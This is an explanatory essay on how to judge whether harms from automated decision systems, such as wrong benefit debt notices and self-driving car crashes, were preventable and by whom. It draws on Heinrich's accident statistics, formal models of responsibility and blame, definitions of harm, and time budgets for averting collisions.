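# When harm from automated decision systems can be prevented, and by whom

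## What makes a harm preventable

An automated decision system makes or carries out decisions with little or no human input in each case. Examples include driverless cars, programs that send out debt notices, and software agents that buy goods or change computer files for their users. When such a system hurts someone, people soon ask whether the harm was preventable. The answer affects compensation, blame, and what engineers and officials change before the next case. The question is much older than computers. Insurers and labour officials were already estimating what percentage of harms were preventable in the 1920s and 1930s, and safety professionals still dispute some of those estimates.

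### Terms

A harm is a loss that falls on someone, such as an injury, a death or money wrongly taken. An accident is the event that brings the loss about, and a hazard is a condition that makes the event possible. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses a stricter definition of hazard from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering: a state of the system that, combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions around it, will lead to a loss. This definition is meant for designers, who cannot control the weather or other people's driving but can often keep their own system out of states in which those conditions would lead to a loss.

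Dobbe also defines the system broadly, to include the people who work with the software and the institutions that set its rules. This adds to the list of agents, where an agent is anyone or anything that could act to prevent the harm, whether the automated system itself, a person, a company or a public body. A program can be an agent in this sense whether or not it thinks or can be held to account.

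Whether a harm is preventable depends on which agent would prevent it and what that agent could do from a given moment on. The sentence "the crash was preventable" leaves out both the agent and the moment, so two people can disagree about it while agreeing on every fact, because one is thinking of the driver in the last two seconds and the other of the manufacturer two years earlier.

### A wrong debt notice

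Suppose an ordinary benefits program compares claimants' declared earnings every night with the wages employers have reported to the tax office. One employer has entered a month's wages twice. On Monday night the program finds a gap of €1,800, classes it as an overpayment and adds a debt notice to a batch of 400. A caseworker has Tuesday and Wednesday to release the batch. The letter reaches the claimant on Friday, and she has 28 days to object before the benefits office starts taking the money out of her payments.

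| Agent | When it can act | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | Monday night | Hold back a notice that rests on two identical wage entries | It has the entries, but its designers wrote no rule for duplicates |
| The caseworker | Tuesday and Wednesday | Open the file, ring the employer, withhold the notice | 400 notices in two eight-hour days leave under two and a half minutes each |
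| The benefits office | Months earlier, and again until it takes the money | Require a check for duplicates, hire staff, suspend collection | It has the money and the authority, but does not know of this claimant |
| The claimant | From Friday, for 28 days | Object and send her payslips | She knows what she earned, but not how the program reached its figure |

Each agent's capability depends on its information, time, resources and agency. Information is what the agent knows or could find out soon enough to use. Time is how long the agent has before acting becomes useless. Resources are money, staff, equipment and computing power. Agency means having an action available that would change the outcome, and the freedom and authority to take it. To some extent, more of one can provide more of another. A larger staff gives each caseworker more time per file, and more time lets the caseworker find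 more information. Agency is harder to increase this way, because more time doesn't help a caseworker who spots an error but has no power to withhold the notice.

The harm also needs to be named carefully. *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, by Heinrich, an official of the Travelers Insurance Company, strictly separates cause, accident and injury. For example, a worker does something unsafe (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks his arm (the injury). In the benefits case, the duplicate entry is the cause, the release of the notice is the accident, and the lost €1,800 is the injury. The claimant can't prevent the duplicate entry or the release of the notice, but she can still prevent the loss of the money, though she may spend a weekend worrying about it.

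System safety engineering has a similar list. In the process model that Dobbe describes, a controller, human or automated, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. Observation and the model together correspond to information, and a way to affect the process is most of agency. Time appears in Leveson's list of control errors, which includes acting at the wrong moment and stopping too soon. None of the four limits corresponds to the goal, because whether an agent could have prevented a harm is separate from whether it was trying to. This distinction is clear for people but less clear for programs, because a program's goal is part of how it is built. One could reasonably argue that a program without a rule for duplicates could not have held the notice back, though its designers could have written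 that rule.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many ran up steep debts and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the system used illegitimate inputs, did not model what a false accusation does to a household, and had no safeguards. If its makers had modeled those consequences, Dobbe argues, they could have ruled out unjustified accusations, partly by giving families proper legal routes to dispute a verdict. On that account, the makers of the system and the policy had the best chance to prevent the harm, before any accusation went out. A family without an effective way to object might know for certain that the accusation was false and still be unable to prevent the harm.

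### Four claims that sound alike

People who call a harm preventable may be making any of four claims. The first is that it was preventable in principle, meaning that someone, at some time, could have averted it by attainable means. The second is that a particular agent could have averted it. The third is that it was foreseeable, meaning that the agent could have expected it with enough probability to justify acting. The fourth is that the agent deserves blame for falling short of what it ought to have done. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

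For most harms, it is easy to imagine an agent who could in principle have prevented them by acting early enough and with the right means. Some writers deny this for certain systems, as the sociologist Charles Perrow did with his "normal accidents". Even when a harm is preventable in principle, the agent nearest the accident may still have been unable to prevent it. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automated control system was not designed to identify the crossing truck, and could not. So the automation, as built, could not have prevented the crash at that moment, but others could have. The Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, and it also faulted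 a design that let the Tesla's driver disengage from driving for long stretches, which the manufacturer could have changed long before.

An agent may also be able to prevent a harm that it has no reason to expect. Suppose that one debt notice in ten thousand rests on a duplicate entry, and nothing on the cover sheet shows it. The caseworker had the authority to withhold the notice, and she could have opened the file and seen the two identical entries in five minutes. But she had no reason to pick that file over the other 399, and checking them all would have taken more than 33 hours. She could therefore have prevented the harm, though she could not have foreseen it. She also had a course of action that she could recognise as one that would work, which was to check the file and stop the notice if the entries matched. Formal definitions of responsibility include this test to address the worry,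 which some readers will share, that she could not really have prevented the harm.

A person who foresees a harm and could prevent it is not always to blame for it. Suppose a caseworker has two files that both look wrong, an hour before a batch of decisions goes out, and has time to resolve only one. One claimant faces eviction, and the other would lose money she could recover on appeal. The caseworker takes the eviction case. She foresaw the other harm and could have prevented it, but few people would blame her for it. Someone may still be to blame for leaving her only an hour to deal with both files.

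Of these claims, a later one can be true when an earlier one is not. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes a death at a plant that produced a highly toxic gas without smell or colour. The gas detection and alarm system had deteriorated over many years. An internal auditor recommended a better one, but management declined to buy it and then cut the maintenance staff by a third. A written procedure required workers to test for gas before entering the enclosed area, but supervisors condoned entry without the test. Detection and alarm both failed, and a worker who went in without testing died. The auditor had evidently foreseen trouble but could only make recommendations. The worker could have prevented the death minutes beforehand by testing for gas. Management could have prevented it much earlier by spending more on detection and maintenance, and the supervisors could have prevented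 it on any day by insisting on the procedure. Manuele counts the worker's omission as a contributing factor but looks first to management's decisions. That seems right as a judgement about where to spend effort, even though the worker could also have prevented the death.

### Heinrich's 98 percent

The best-known attempt to count preventable accidents shows the problem with calling harm preventable without saying who could prevent it. In 1931 Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, based on 75,000 cases, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He attributed 88 percent of accidents to the unsafe acts of persons and 10 percent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and called the remaining 2 percent unpreventable. The widely cited figure of 98 percent preventable is the sum of the first two classes. Manuele reports these ratios from Heinrich's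 own editions, and Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* gives the same numbers. Similarly high estimates were circulating before Heinrich's book. BLS (1926), a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, includes a conference invitation whose writer cites experts as saying that 85 percent of industrial accidents were preventable.

Heinrich seems to have also given a much lower figure. SAFTENG's *Safety Thought of the Week…Defending Heinrich again* transcribes a list of principles from his 1943 text for warehouse managers. According to the transcription, at least 50 percent of all accidents are "practically preventable", and at least 98 percent are preventable "except for monetary or other practical considerations". A website's transcription is weaker evidence for the exact wording than Manuele's page-by-page citations are for the 88-10-2 ratios. If it is accurate, though, the qualification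 about monetary and practical considerations is the most useful part of the dispute over Heinrich's figures.

The machines and workers are the same in both counts, but the assumed agent is different. The 98 percent figure is for an agent for whom money and practical difficulty are no obstacle, while the 50 percent figure is for one closer to a real employer with a limited budget. About half of all accidents are therefore preventable by the first agent but not the second. The number of preventable wrong debt notices would also depend on the benefits office's resources. With a month and a hundred caseworkers, the office could stop nearly every wrong notice, but with two days and one caseworker it would stop only the few that look odd at a glance.

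None of these percentages is very reliable. Manuele tried to find Heinrich's research files and failed, and Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of the book, told him it was based entirely on the earlier editions. The insurance claims and plant records were poor evidence because they rarely recorded causes. Heinrich's method was a bigger problem. He attributed each accident to either an unsafe act or a mechanical condition, never both, and advised investigators to stop at the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause". That rule leads investigators to focus on whoever was nearest to the injury. In an example from his earlier paper, a worker removes the guard from the gears of a lathe, against instructions, and is injured, and Heinrich wants the cause recorded as disregard of instruction. A modern engineer would ask why the worker removed the guard. Bruce Main, a safety consultant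 interviewed by Safety+Health, points out that a design may encourage the unsafe act, as when a worker has to defeat an interlock to clear a machine.

Studies that allowed more than one cause per accident had very different results. Manuele cites a study of 91,773 cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, in which hazardous conditions figured in 92 percent of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93 percent. At least 85 percent of the nonfatal injuries must therefore have involved both (92 + 93 − 100). In most of those cases, there was probably more than one point at which someone could have prevented the injury, and more than one person or firm in a position to do so. A table that assigns each accident a single cause leaves out the other opportunities for prevention.

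Manuele prefers a rule associated with the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85 percent of problems lie in the system, which is management's responsibility, and only 15 percent with the worker. He says he reached a comparable conclusion after reading more than 1,700 incident reports, but he also says in the same article that about 80 percent of them had inadequate information on causes and that the reports are not a sound basis for conclusions. So the newer ratio is hardly better founded than the old one, at least as a count. The two ratios need not conflict, because 88 percent of accidents could involve an act that a worker might have avoided while 85 percent involve a condition that management might have removed.

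Heinrich's defenders have a point. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, observes that without the data nobody can verify Heinrich's findings or categorically refute them, and reports that Paul Difford made much the same point in a reply to Manuele. The lack of data protects Heinrich from refutation, but it also leaves no reason to use his numbers. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a close reading of the 1941 edition, stresses that the 88 percent refers only to direct causes, and calls the way Heinrich reached it "rather arbitrary". More relevant here, Heinrich never held that workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Safety+Health quotes his eighth axiom, under which management has the best opportunity and ability to prevent them, and therefore the responsibility. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich’s Local Rationality*, complains that recent critics seldom ask why Heinrich's views made sense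 to him. One plausible answer is that he classified accidents by the last act before the injury but gave management the duty to prevent them, and that many readers took his classification to mean that the duty fell on workers.

### The order of an inquiry

Anyone judging whether a particular harm was preventable can save work by following three steps in order. The first, before examining the facts, is to define what it would mean for a given agent to have been able to avert the harm, precisely enough that an agent could fail the test. The second is to find how much time the agent had between the first sign of danger it could detect and the last moment at which acting would still have helped. Agents that had no such time can be ruled out, however well informed or well funded they were. The third is to establish what the remaining agents could have known and what means and authority they had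 to act.

Those findings describe what the agent was able to do. Judging whether it used that ability well enough requires a comparison, perhaps with a competent and careful human driver. It is better to choose the comparison openly, before anyone knows who would be cleared of blame. Designers can ask the same questions before an accident, when they can still give an agent the time, information or authority it would otherwise lack. Investigators have to ask them afterwards, when knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge fairly.

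## How to test whether an agent could have prevented a harm

Logicians and computer scientists have written several definitions of when an agent could have prevented a harm. They usually present these as definitions of blame, but most are based on the ability to prevent an outcome, and that part is useful even to someone who doesn't want to assign blame.

### A strategy that would have worked

In July 2018 a four-year-old boy in Muscoy, California, accidentally shot his two-year-old cousin, who died in hospital. The police arrested her grandfather, a convicted felon who could not legally have a gun. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses the case to distinguish making a harm certain from being able to prevent it. The grandfather did not make the death certain, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

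Under one definition, a person or group is blamable for an outcome if it occurred and they had a strategy to prevent it. The strategy has to work whatever other people do and however chance turns out. In a model of a shooting, for example, a man can hide a gun or leave it exposed. A girl always lives if he hides it, but may die if he leaves it exposed. Hiding the gun is therefore a strategy to prevent her death, so he is blamable if he leaves it exposed and she dies.

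This definition excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't account for what the agent knew. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe still has a strategy for opening it under this definition, because some sequence of numbers would work.

### Knowing which strategy works

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives a traffic example. A self-driving truck should yield to a car at an intersection, but its brakes have failed. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights and that it isn't slowing down, but she can't tell exactly how fast it is going, so she doesn't know whether to speed up or slow down to avoid a collision.

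| | The truck is going slowly | The truck is going fast |
|---|---|---|
| The car speeds up | No collision | Collision |
| The car slows down | Collision | No collision |

The truck is in fact going slowly, the driver slows down, and they collide. She had a strategy that would have prevented the collision, which was to speed up. She knew that one of her two options would work, but she didn't know which one, and neither works at both of the truck's possible speeds. The revised definition therefore requires a single strategy that works in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. This is called a know-how strategy, and the driver had none.

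Suppose a self-driving car takes her place and receives the truck's exact speed by radio. This car can tell the two columns apart, so speeding up is a know-how strategy for it. If it slows down and collides, it could have prevented the collision. Only the information has changed, since the road, the truck and the available manoeuvres are the same as before.

The requirement is very strict, because the strategy must work in every situation the agent can't rule out, however improbable. Suppose that slowing down never helps, and that speeding up helps only if the truck is going slowly. The driver then has no know-how strategy, yet slowing down would be a strange choice. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) covers this case. It defines an agent's responsibility as inexcusable if some alternative would have averted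 the harm and done at least as well as the agent's actual choice in every other circumstance the agent had to allow for. By this definition, the driver who slows down has no excuse here, but she has one in the original version, because there each option works in a case where the other fails.

Neither definition accounts for the drawbacks of acting. The caseworker with the batch of 400 debt notices, for example, could have withheld all of them. She knew that this would keep every wrong notice from going out, so it was a know-how strategy, and no other action open to her would have stopped more of them. But it would also have kept the office from collecting any of the money that people really owed. Most readers will want a test that takes these drawbacks into account.

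### What acting would have cost

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree between 0 and 1. For a given alternative, the degree is:

(fall in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

The fall in probability is the chance of harm given what the agent did, minus the chance of harm under the alternative. It counts as zero if the alternative would not have made the harm less likely. The extra cost is the cost of the alternative minus the cost of what the agent did, and it counts as zero if the alternative would have cost no more. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of the most expensive available action. The agent's overall degree is the highest degree that any alternative gives.

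Suppose a caseworker has a doubtful file. Releasing the notice at once takes no extra time but carries a 0.30 chance that the claimant wrongly loses money. Calling the employer would reduce this chance to 0.05 but take 20 more minutes. If N is 100 minutes, the degree is 0.25 × 80/100, or 0.20. She could also check the full wage records, which would reduce the chance to zero but take 60 more minutes.

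| N, in minutes | Degree from not ringing | Degree from not checking the full records | Overall degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| 260 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 1,000 | 0.245 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

N is the extra cost at which the agent would have a complete excuse. If the office sets N at 100, an alternative that needed 100 more minutes of work would excuse the caseworker entirely, and one that needed 50 would half excuse her. As N grows, cost matters less, and the two degrees approach 0.25 and 0.30, the plain falls in probability. N also affects which alternative the office holds her to. Below 260, her main failing is not ringing the employer, and above 260 it is not checking the full records. Logs and testimony can't settle N, because it depends on how much effort the office thinks a claimant's money is worth. Halpern accepts that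 the choice is somewhat subjective and expects it to vary with the situation. He thinks cost should count heavily in the case of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob, even though the fall in probability is 1, the largest possible.

Out of 100 such files, about 30 would end in harm if the caseworker released the notices at once, and about 5 if she called first. Calling first would therefore prevent at least 25 of the 30 harms. So once a claimant has been wrongly charged, the chance that a call would have prevented it is at least five in six, not the 20 percent that a degree of 0.20 might suggest. The degree is low because the harm was not very likely to begin with and because the call took time, and both matter more for blame than for prevention.

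The formula also applies to one outcome at a time, so an agent is to blame for a harm only if another action would have made that particular harm less likely. In another of Halpern's examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save five of them but reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it has no blame for the five deaths and, ignoring cost, a degree of blame of 0.8 for the sixth.

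*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) counts an outcome as preventable by a group at cost *s* if the group had a strategy to prevent it that cost no more than *s* in total. Its main example is the death of a two-year-old girl in Foshan, China, in 2011. A van ran her over, and 18 people passed by before a stranger moved her to the side of the road. The paper's simplified version has three passers-by, each of whom can help by paying 1,000 yuan towards her medical bill. Help from the first or second would save her, but the third arrives too late. The first and second could therefore each have prevented the death at a cost of 1,000 yuan, but at 999 yuan nobody could have, even acting together. The third could not have prevented it alone, however high the limit on cost.

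A ceiling is less precise than a degree, but people who approve or oversee a system often find it easier to use, because an office can publish a budget and keep to it. Heinrich's figures of 98 percent and 50 percent appear to differ in roughly this way.

The test also depends on which costs are counted. Halpern counts only the extra cost over what the agent actually did, which Cao and Naumov call relative sacrifice. Cao and Naumov count the whole cost of the preventive action, which they call absolute sacrifice. Suppose the first passer-by ignores the girl and spends his 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his ill child. Helping her would have cost him nothing extra, so his relative sacrifice is zero, but he would have had to give up the wheelchair. Cao and Naumov think absolute sacrifice is probably the better measure here, and that relative sacrifice suits cases of corner-cutting, where spending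 slightly more could have prevented a tragedy. Most decisions about automated systems seem closer to corner-cutting, since the developer was already going to spend money on the system and could have spent a little more on a check.

### When no one person could have changed the outcome

The tests so far give odd results when several agents contribute to a harm. Suppose two reviewers at the benefits office, Anna and Ben, are both assigned the same debt notice, which needs only one signature to be released. The notice is wrong, and both sign it without reading it. If only one of them had refused, the other's signature would still have released it. So neither could have prevented the harm alone, even though they could easily have prevented it by both refusing.

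*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines three relations between a person and an outcome. A person is actively responsible if her actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and the outcome was avoidable at the start. She is passively responsible if she could have prevented it with everyone else's actions unchanged. She is contributively responsible if she belonged to some group whose actions guaranteed the outcome but would not have guaranteed it without hers. The table applies these definitions to Anna when everyone signs, under different rules for releasing a notice.

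| Rule for releasing a notice | Actively responsible | Passively responsible | Contributively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature out of two | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two signatures out of two | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two signatures out of three | No | No | Yes |

Only passive responsibility means that Anna could have prevented the harm, and she has it only when the office requires both signatures. She is equally careless in every row. The last row matches an example in the paper, in which three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough. Parker and colleagues also prove that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. However, there may be no contributor who could have prevented the outcome alone.

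The definition of passive responsibility keeps the other people's actions as they were, while Naumov and Tao require a strategy that works whatever the others do. The two tests give different answers if one signature is enough for the notice to go out, and Anna signs but Ben refuses. Anna had no guaranteed way to stop the notice, since Ben might have signed. But because Ben refused, Anna would have stopped it by refusing too. An investigator knows what Ben did, so it makes sense to keep his refusal fixed and conclude that Anna could have prevented the harm.

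When Anna decides whether to sign, she doesn't know what Ben will do. She can still ask whether her signature could make the difference, and it could, if Ben refuses. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent avoids plans that could make it passively responsible for a harm, the harm does not occur unless it was inevitable. The agents don't need to communicate. If Anna and Ben both follow this rule for notices they haven't read, neither signs, and the notice stays in the office.

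In larger groups, one person's effect on the outcome can be almost zero. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each correctly believes that at least 10 others will overfish, so he does too. Halpern's formula gives each fisherman a degree of blameworthiness close to zero because one man's restraint would hardly have changed the chance of collapse, even though the group could clearly have saved the fish.

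Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by applying the formula to the group and including the cost of coordinating. If the fishermen share no language and have no means of agreeing on anything, that cost is very high and the group's degree is low. If they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, the group's degree is high. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's degree among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each member adds to every group he or she might join. Suppose each of the two reviewers under the one-signature rule was certain to sign. Each alone has a degree of zero. If talking to each other cost nothing, the pair has a degree of 1, and each reviewer gets a share of 0.5. If they worked on different nights and comparing notes would have cost 40 on a scale where N is 100, the pair's degree falls to 0.6 and each share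 to 0.3.

Each person's share of the blame depends a good deal on what they believed and on what changing course would have cost them. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, all seven members of a committee want a bill that needs four votes to pass, but five vote no. One of the five believed that switching her vote would cost her 2,000, and her share is 0.073. Another had the same beliefs except that switching would cost her 500, and her share is 0.120. A member who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. Not everyone accepts that blame can be divided this way. The philosopher Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the ingredients in combination and not in fixed portions from each. A share of 0.5 describes how to divide blame and does not mean that Anna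 had half a chance of stopping the notice. For prevention, the useful finding is that the pair could have stopped it, and so could whoever decided that one signature was enough.

### Warning someone who could act

Sometimes one agent has the information and another has the power to act. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic that he intended to buy a gun and murder Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychiatrist told the campus police. Less than two months after making the threat, in October, Poddar killed her. Tarasoff's parents could have taken her away on a long holiday, but they didn't know when she would be in danger.

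*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) reduces the case to a choice between a holiday in October and one in November. The parents could not tell which month was dangerous, so they did not know which holiday would prevent the death. The university could tell, so it knew how the parents could have prevented it. The paper's definition requires that the harm occurred and that one party (here, the parents) had a strategy that worked in every situation the other party (the university) could not tell apart from the real one. The parents sued the university, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists in this position have a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

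The failed truck fits the same pattern. Its control system could measure its speed, the one fact the human driver lacked, but it broadcast a signal that only self-driving cars could receive. A message she could read would have made the collision avoidable, without making either vehicle quicker or stronger. However, the definition doesn't require that the informed party could reach the other, or that the other would have believed the warning and acted on it. Someone who applies it to a real system has to check those conditions separately, because an alert that nobody receives doesn't give anyone a know-how strategy.

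### Harmed compared with what?

All these tests assume that everyone agrees on what the harm was. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that the obvious definition, that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it, misses some harms and counts some things that aren't harms. In one of the paper's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by this definition the heart attack did him no harm, even though it killed him.

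The comparison can also indicate harm where there is none. Suppose a benefits office correctly takes back €1,800 that a claimant was overpaid. She would have been better off if the office had done nothing, but it is hard to say that the office harmed her, since she was never entitled to the money.

Beckers and colleagues replace the plain comparison with two conditions. The outcome must be worse for the person than some default, and taking the action rather than some alternative must have caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation lets an investigator hold some facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the investigator keeps that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. In the benefits case, the natural default is what the claimant is legally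 entitled to, and only a wrong notice leaves her with less than that.

People can disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but probably not in European countries where nobody expects one. They see this flexibility as an advantage. However, people can't use the definition to settle a dispute about what someone was owed, though they can use it to see that this is what they disagree about.

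An example from Beckers and colleagues shows that a self-driving car can harm its driver even when it could not have kept him from being hurt. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert him, and it steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. His outcome scores 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, steering into the fence harmed him. But if the car's only options were the fence and the collision, the alternative would have been worse, and they say that the car harmed him without strictly harming him.

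Bob claims he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and if alerting him counts as one of the car's options, then the car strictly harmed him and could have prevented the injury. So he and the manufacturer can agree on the default and on what happened but still disagree about which options the car had. That depends both on how quickly Bob could have reacted and on whether an option the designers left out counts as the car's or theirs. It seems more accurate to count it as theirs, since no one could have made the car use it in those 8 seconds.

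### Blame without an alternative

Tests of prevention come from an old principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged this principle in 1969 with what are now called Frankfurt cases. Suppose a caseworker knows that a notice is wrong and releases it out of spite. Unknown to her, a supervisor has set the computer to send it at midnight whatever she does. She could not have prevented the harm, yet she seems just as much to blame as if the supervisor had done nothing.

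One reply is that she did have an alternative, because she could have refused to release the notice. On this view, she is to blame for what she decided and tried to do, and the harm is irrelevant to her blame. Frankfurt's own version is designed to block this reply. The backup is now someone who watches her brain and will make her decide to release the notice at the first sign that she is about to refuse. She shows no such sign and releases it for her own reasons.

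Defenders of the principle answer that even here she could have shown the sign. Critics find this alternative too slight to matter, since showing an involuntary sign is hardly a way of doing the right thing. A stronger answer depends on how reliably the sign predicts her decision. If it predicts perfectly, something had apparently fixed her decision in advance, and people who think such decisions are not free will not agree that she is to blame. If it predicts imperfectly, she could have refused after all. Philosophers still disagree about whether any version of the example escapes this dilemma.

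The simpler version with the midnight backup is more useful for asking whether a harm was preventable, and it is consistent with the tests. It has the same structure as the heart attack and cannonball cases. The caseworker's action caused the harm, and she could not have prevented it, but the supervisor could have. However, the example undermines the inference from "she could not have prevented it" to "she is not to blame", so an investigator should not make that inference automatically.

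Frankfurt also discussed coercion, which Naumov and Tao mention as another limit on the principle. A caseworker whose manager threatens to dismiss her unless she releases the notice can still withhold it, so she could have prevented the harm, but she would have lost her job. Halpern's formula can include that loss as a cost, and how far it excuses her then depends on N.

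## How to find the last moment at which harm can be averted

An agent's intervention window runs from the first sign of danger it could detect to the last moment when acting still helps. Within that window, the agent has to detect the danger, decide what to do, do it, and wait for the action to take effect. If these steps together take longer than the window, the agent could not have averted the harm after that first sign, though it may have had a chance earlier.

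### The time budget

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a time budget for pilots who have to avoid a mid-air collision by looking out of the cockpit. Its advisory circular *AC 90 48D CHG 1* lists six delays, which fall under the four steps as follows.

| Step | What the pilot or aircraft does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | See the object (0.1), recognise an aircraft (1.0), realise that it is on a collision course (5.0) | 6.1 |
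| Decision | Choose to turn left or right | 4.0 |
| Action | Move the controls | 0.4 |
| Delay before the effect | Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 |
| Total | | 12.5 |

General Aviation News' *Rash of mid-air collisions leads FAA to update see and avoid AC* (2022) gives the same total of 12.5 seconds for a later edition. Realising that the other aircraft is on a collision course and choosing a direction take 9 of those seconds, so moving the controls faster would save almost no time. The total also does not include refocusing. According to General Aviation News, a pilot who has been looking at a dark instrument panel needs another 1 to 2 seconds to focus on an aircraft a mile away.

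Sometimes pilots have too little time to avoid a collision. An FAA safety page describes a jet and a light twin-engined aircraft closing at about 750 mph. It gives 10 seconds as the minimum time a pilot needs to avoid a collision, but these aircraft are less than 10 seconds apart when the pilots can first detect each other. Neither pilot can reliably prevent the collision by keeping a lookout, but someone could have prevented it by separating the aircraft earlier. In most mid-air collisions, according to the same page, at least one pilot could have seen the other aircraft in time.

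### A car and a fixed obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 7 m/s². Once it starts braking, it needs v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. That is 400/14, or 28.6 m. Before braking starts, the car covers 20 m for every second of delay. Suppose also that an automated driving system has a delay of 0.5 s and a human driver has one of 1.5 s. (Real human delays vary, and regulators use several models of them.)

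| Agent | Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 0.5 s | 10 m | 28.6 m | 38.6 m |
| Human driver | 1.5 s | 30 m | 28.6 m | 58.6 m |

If a fixed obstacle first becomes visible at 45 m, the automated system can stop 6.4 m short of it, but the human driver can't stop in time. The brakes must take hold at least 28.6 m from the obstacle, and the car reaches that point 0.82 s after the obstacle becomes visible. The window is therefore 0.82 s for both the system and the driver, and only the system's delay is short enough.

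The human driver starts braking 15 m from the obstacle and hits it at 13.8 m/s, or about 50 km/h. She could not prevent the collision by braking, but she could remove about half of the car's kinetic energy before impact. If the harm is a death that would have occurred at 72 km/h but not at 50, she may have been able to prevent it. She could also have stopped in time if she had been driving at 60 km/h when the obstacle appeared, though she would have had to choose that speed before she saw any danger.

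The human driver could also swerve. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, points out that combining braking with swerving is often more effective at highway speeds. As a rough calculation, if the car can brake or accelerate sideways at 7 m/s², it needs about 0.76 s to move 2 m to the side. At 20 m/s it covers 15.1 m in that time, but needs 28.6 m to stop. At 10 m/s, swerving takes 7.6 m and braking 7.1 m. Swerving has the advantage at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. With 15 m left, the driver might just miss a narrow obstacle if the next lane is empty. An investigator who considers only braking could wrongly conclude that nobody in her position could have avoided the crash.

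### When no action helps any more

Roboticists say a system is in an inevitable collision state when a collision will eventually occur whatever the system does next. Fraichard and Asama introduced the concept in *Inevitable collision states*. A state here means everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as position, heading and speed. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall, which it can no longer avoid by braking or steering.

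For a car heading towards a wall with braking as its only option, a state is inevitable when

distance to the wall < v × delay + v²/2a

The formula gives the car's own stopping distance when the delay is set to zero, and the distance a particular agent needs to stop the car when that agent's delay is included. At 20 m/s, the car can stop from anywhere beyond 28.6 m, but the human driver can't stop it in time if she is within 58.6 m of the wall when she first sees it.

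For more complicated systems, an analyst can find these states by working backwards from the harm, as in reachability analysis. She lists the states in which the harm is occurring, then adds every state from which all available actions lead, one short time step later, to a state already on the list. She repeats this until the list stops growing. The states left off the list are those from which some course of action keeps the system out of harm indefinitely. Control theorists call this set the viability kernel, or more loosely the safe set. The last moment at which an agent can avert the harm is just before the system leaves the safe set.

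*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses a version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability that gives each state a number whose sign shows whether the state is safe. In simple cases, the number is the smallest clearance the system would ever have if it took the best available action. When the obstacle appears at 45 m, the number is 6.4 m for the automated system and −13.6 m for the human driver.

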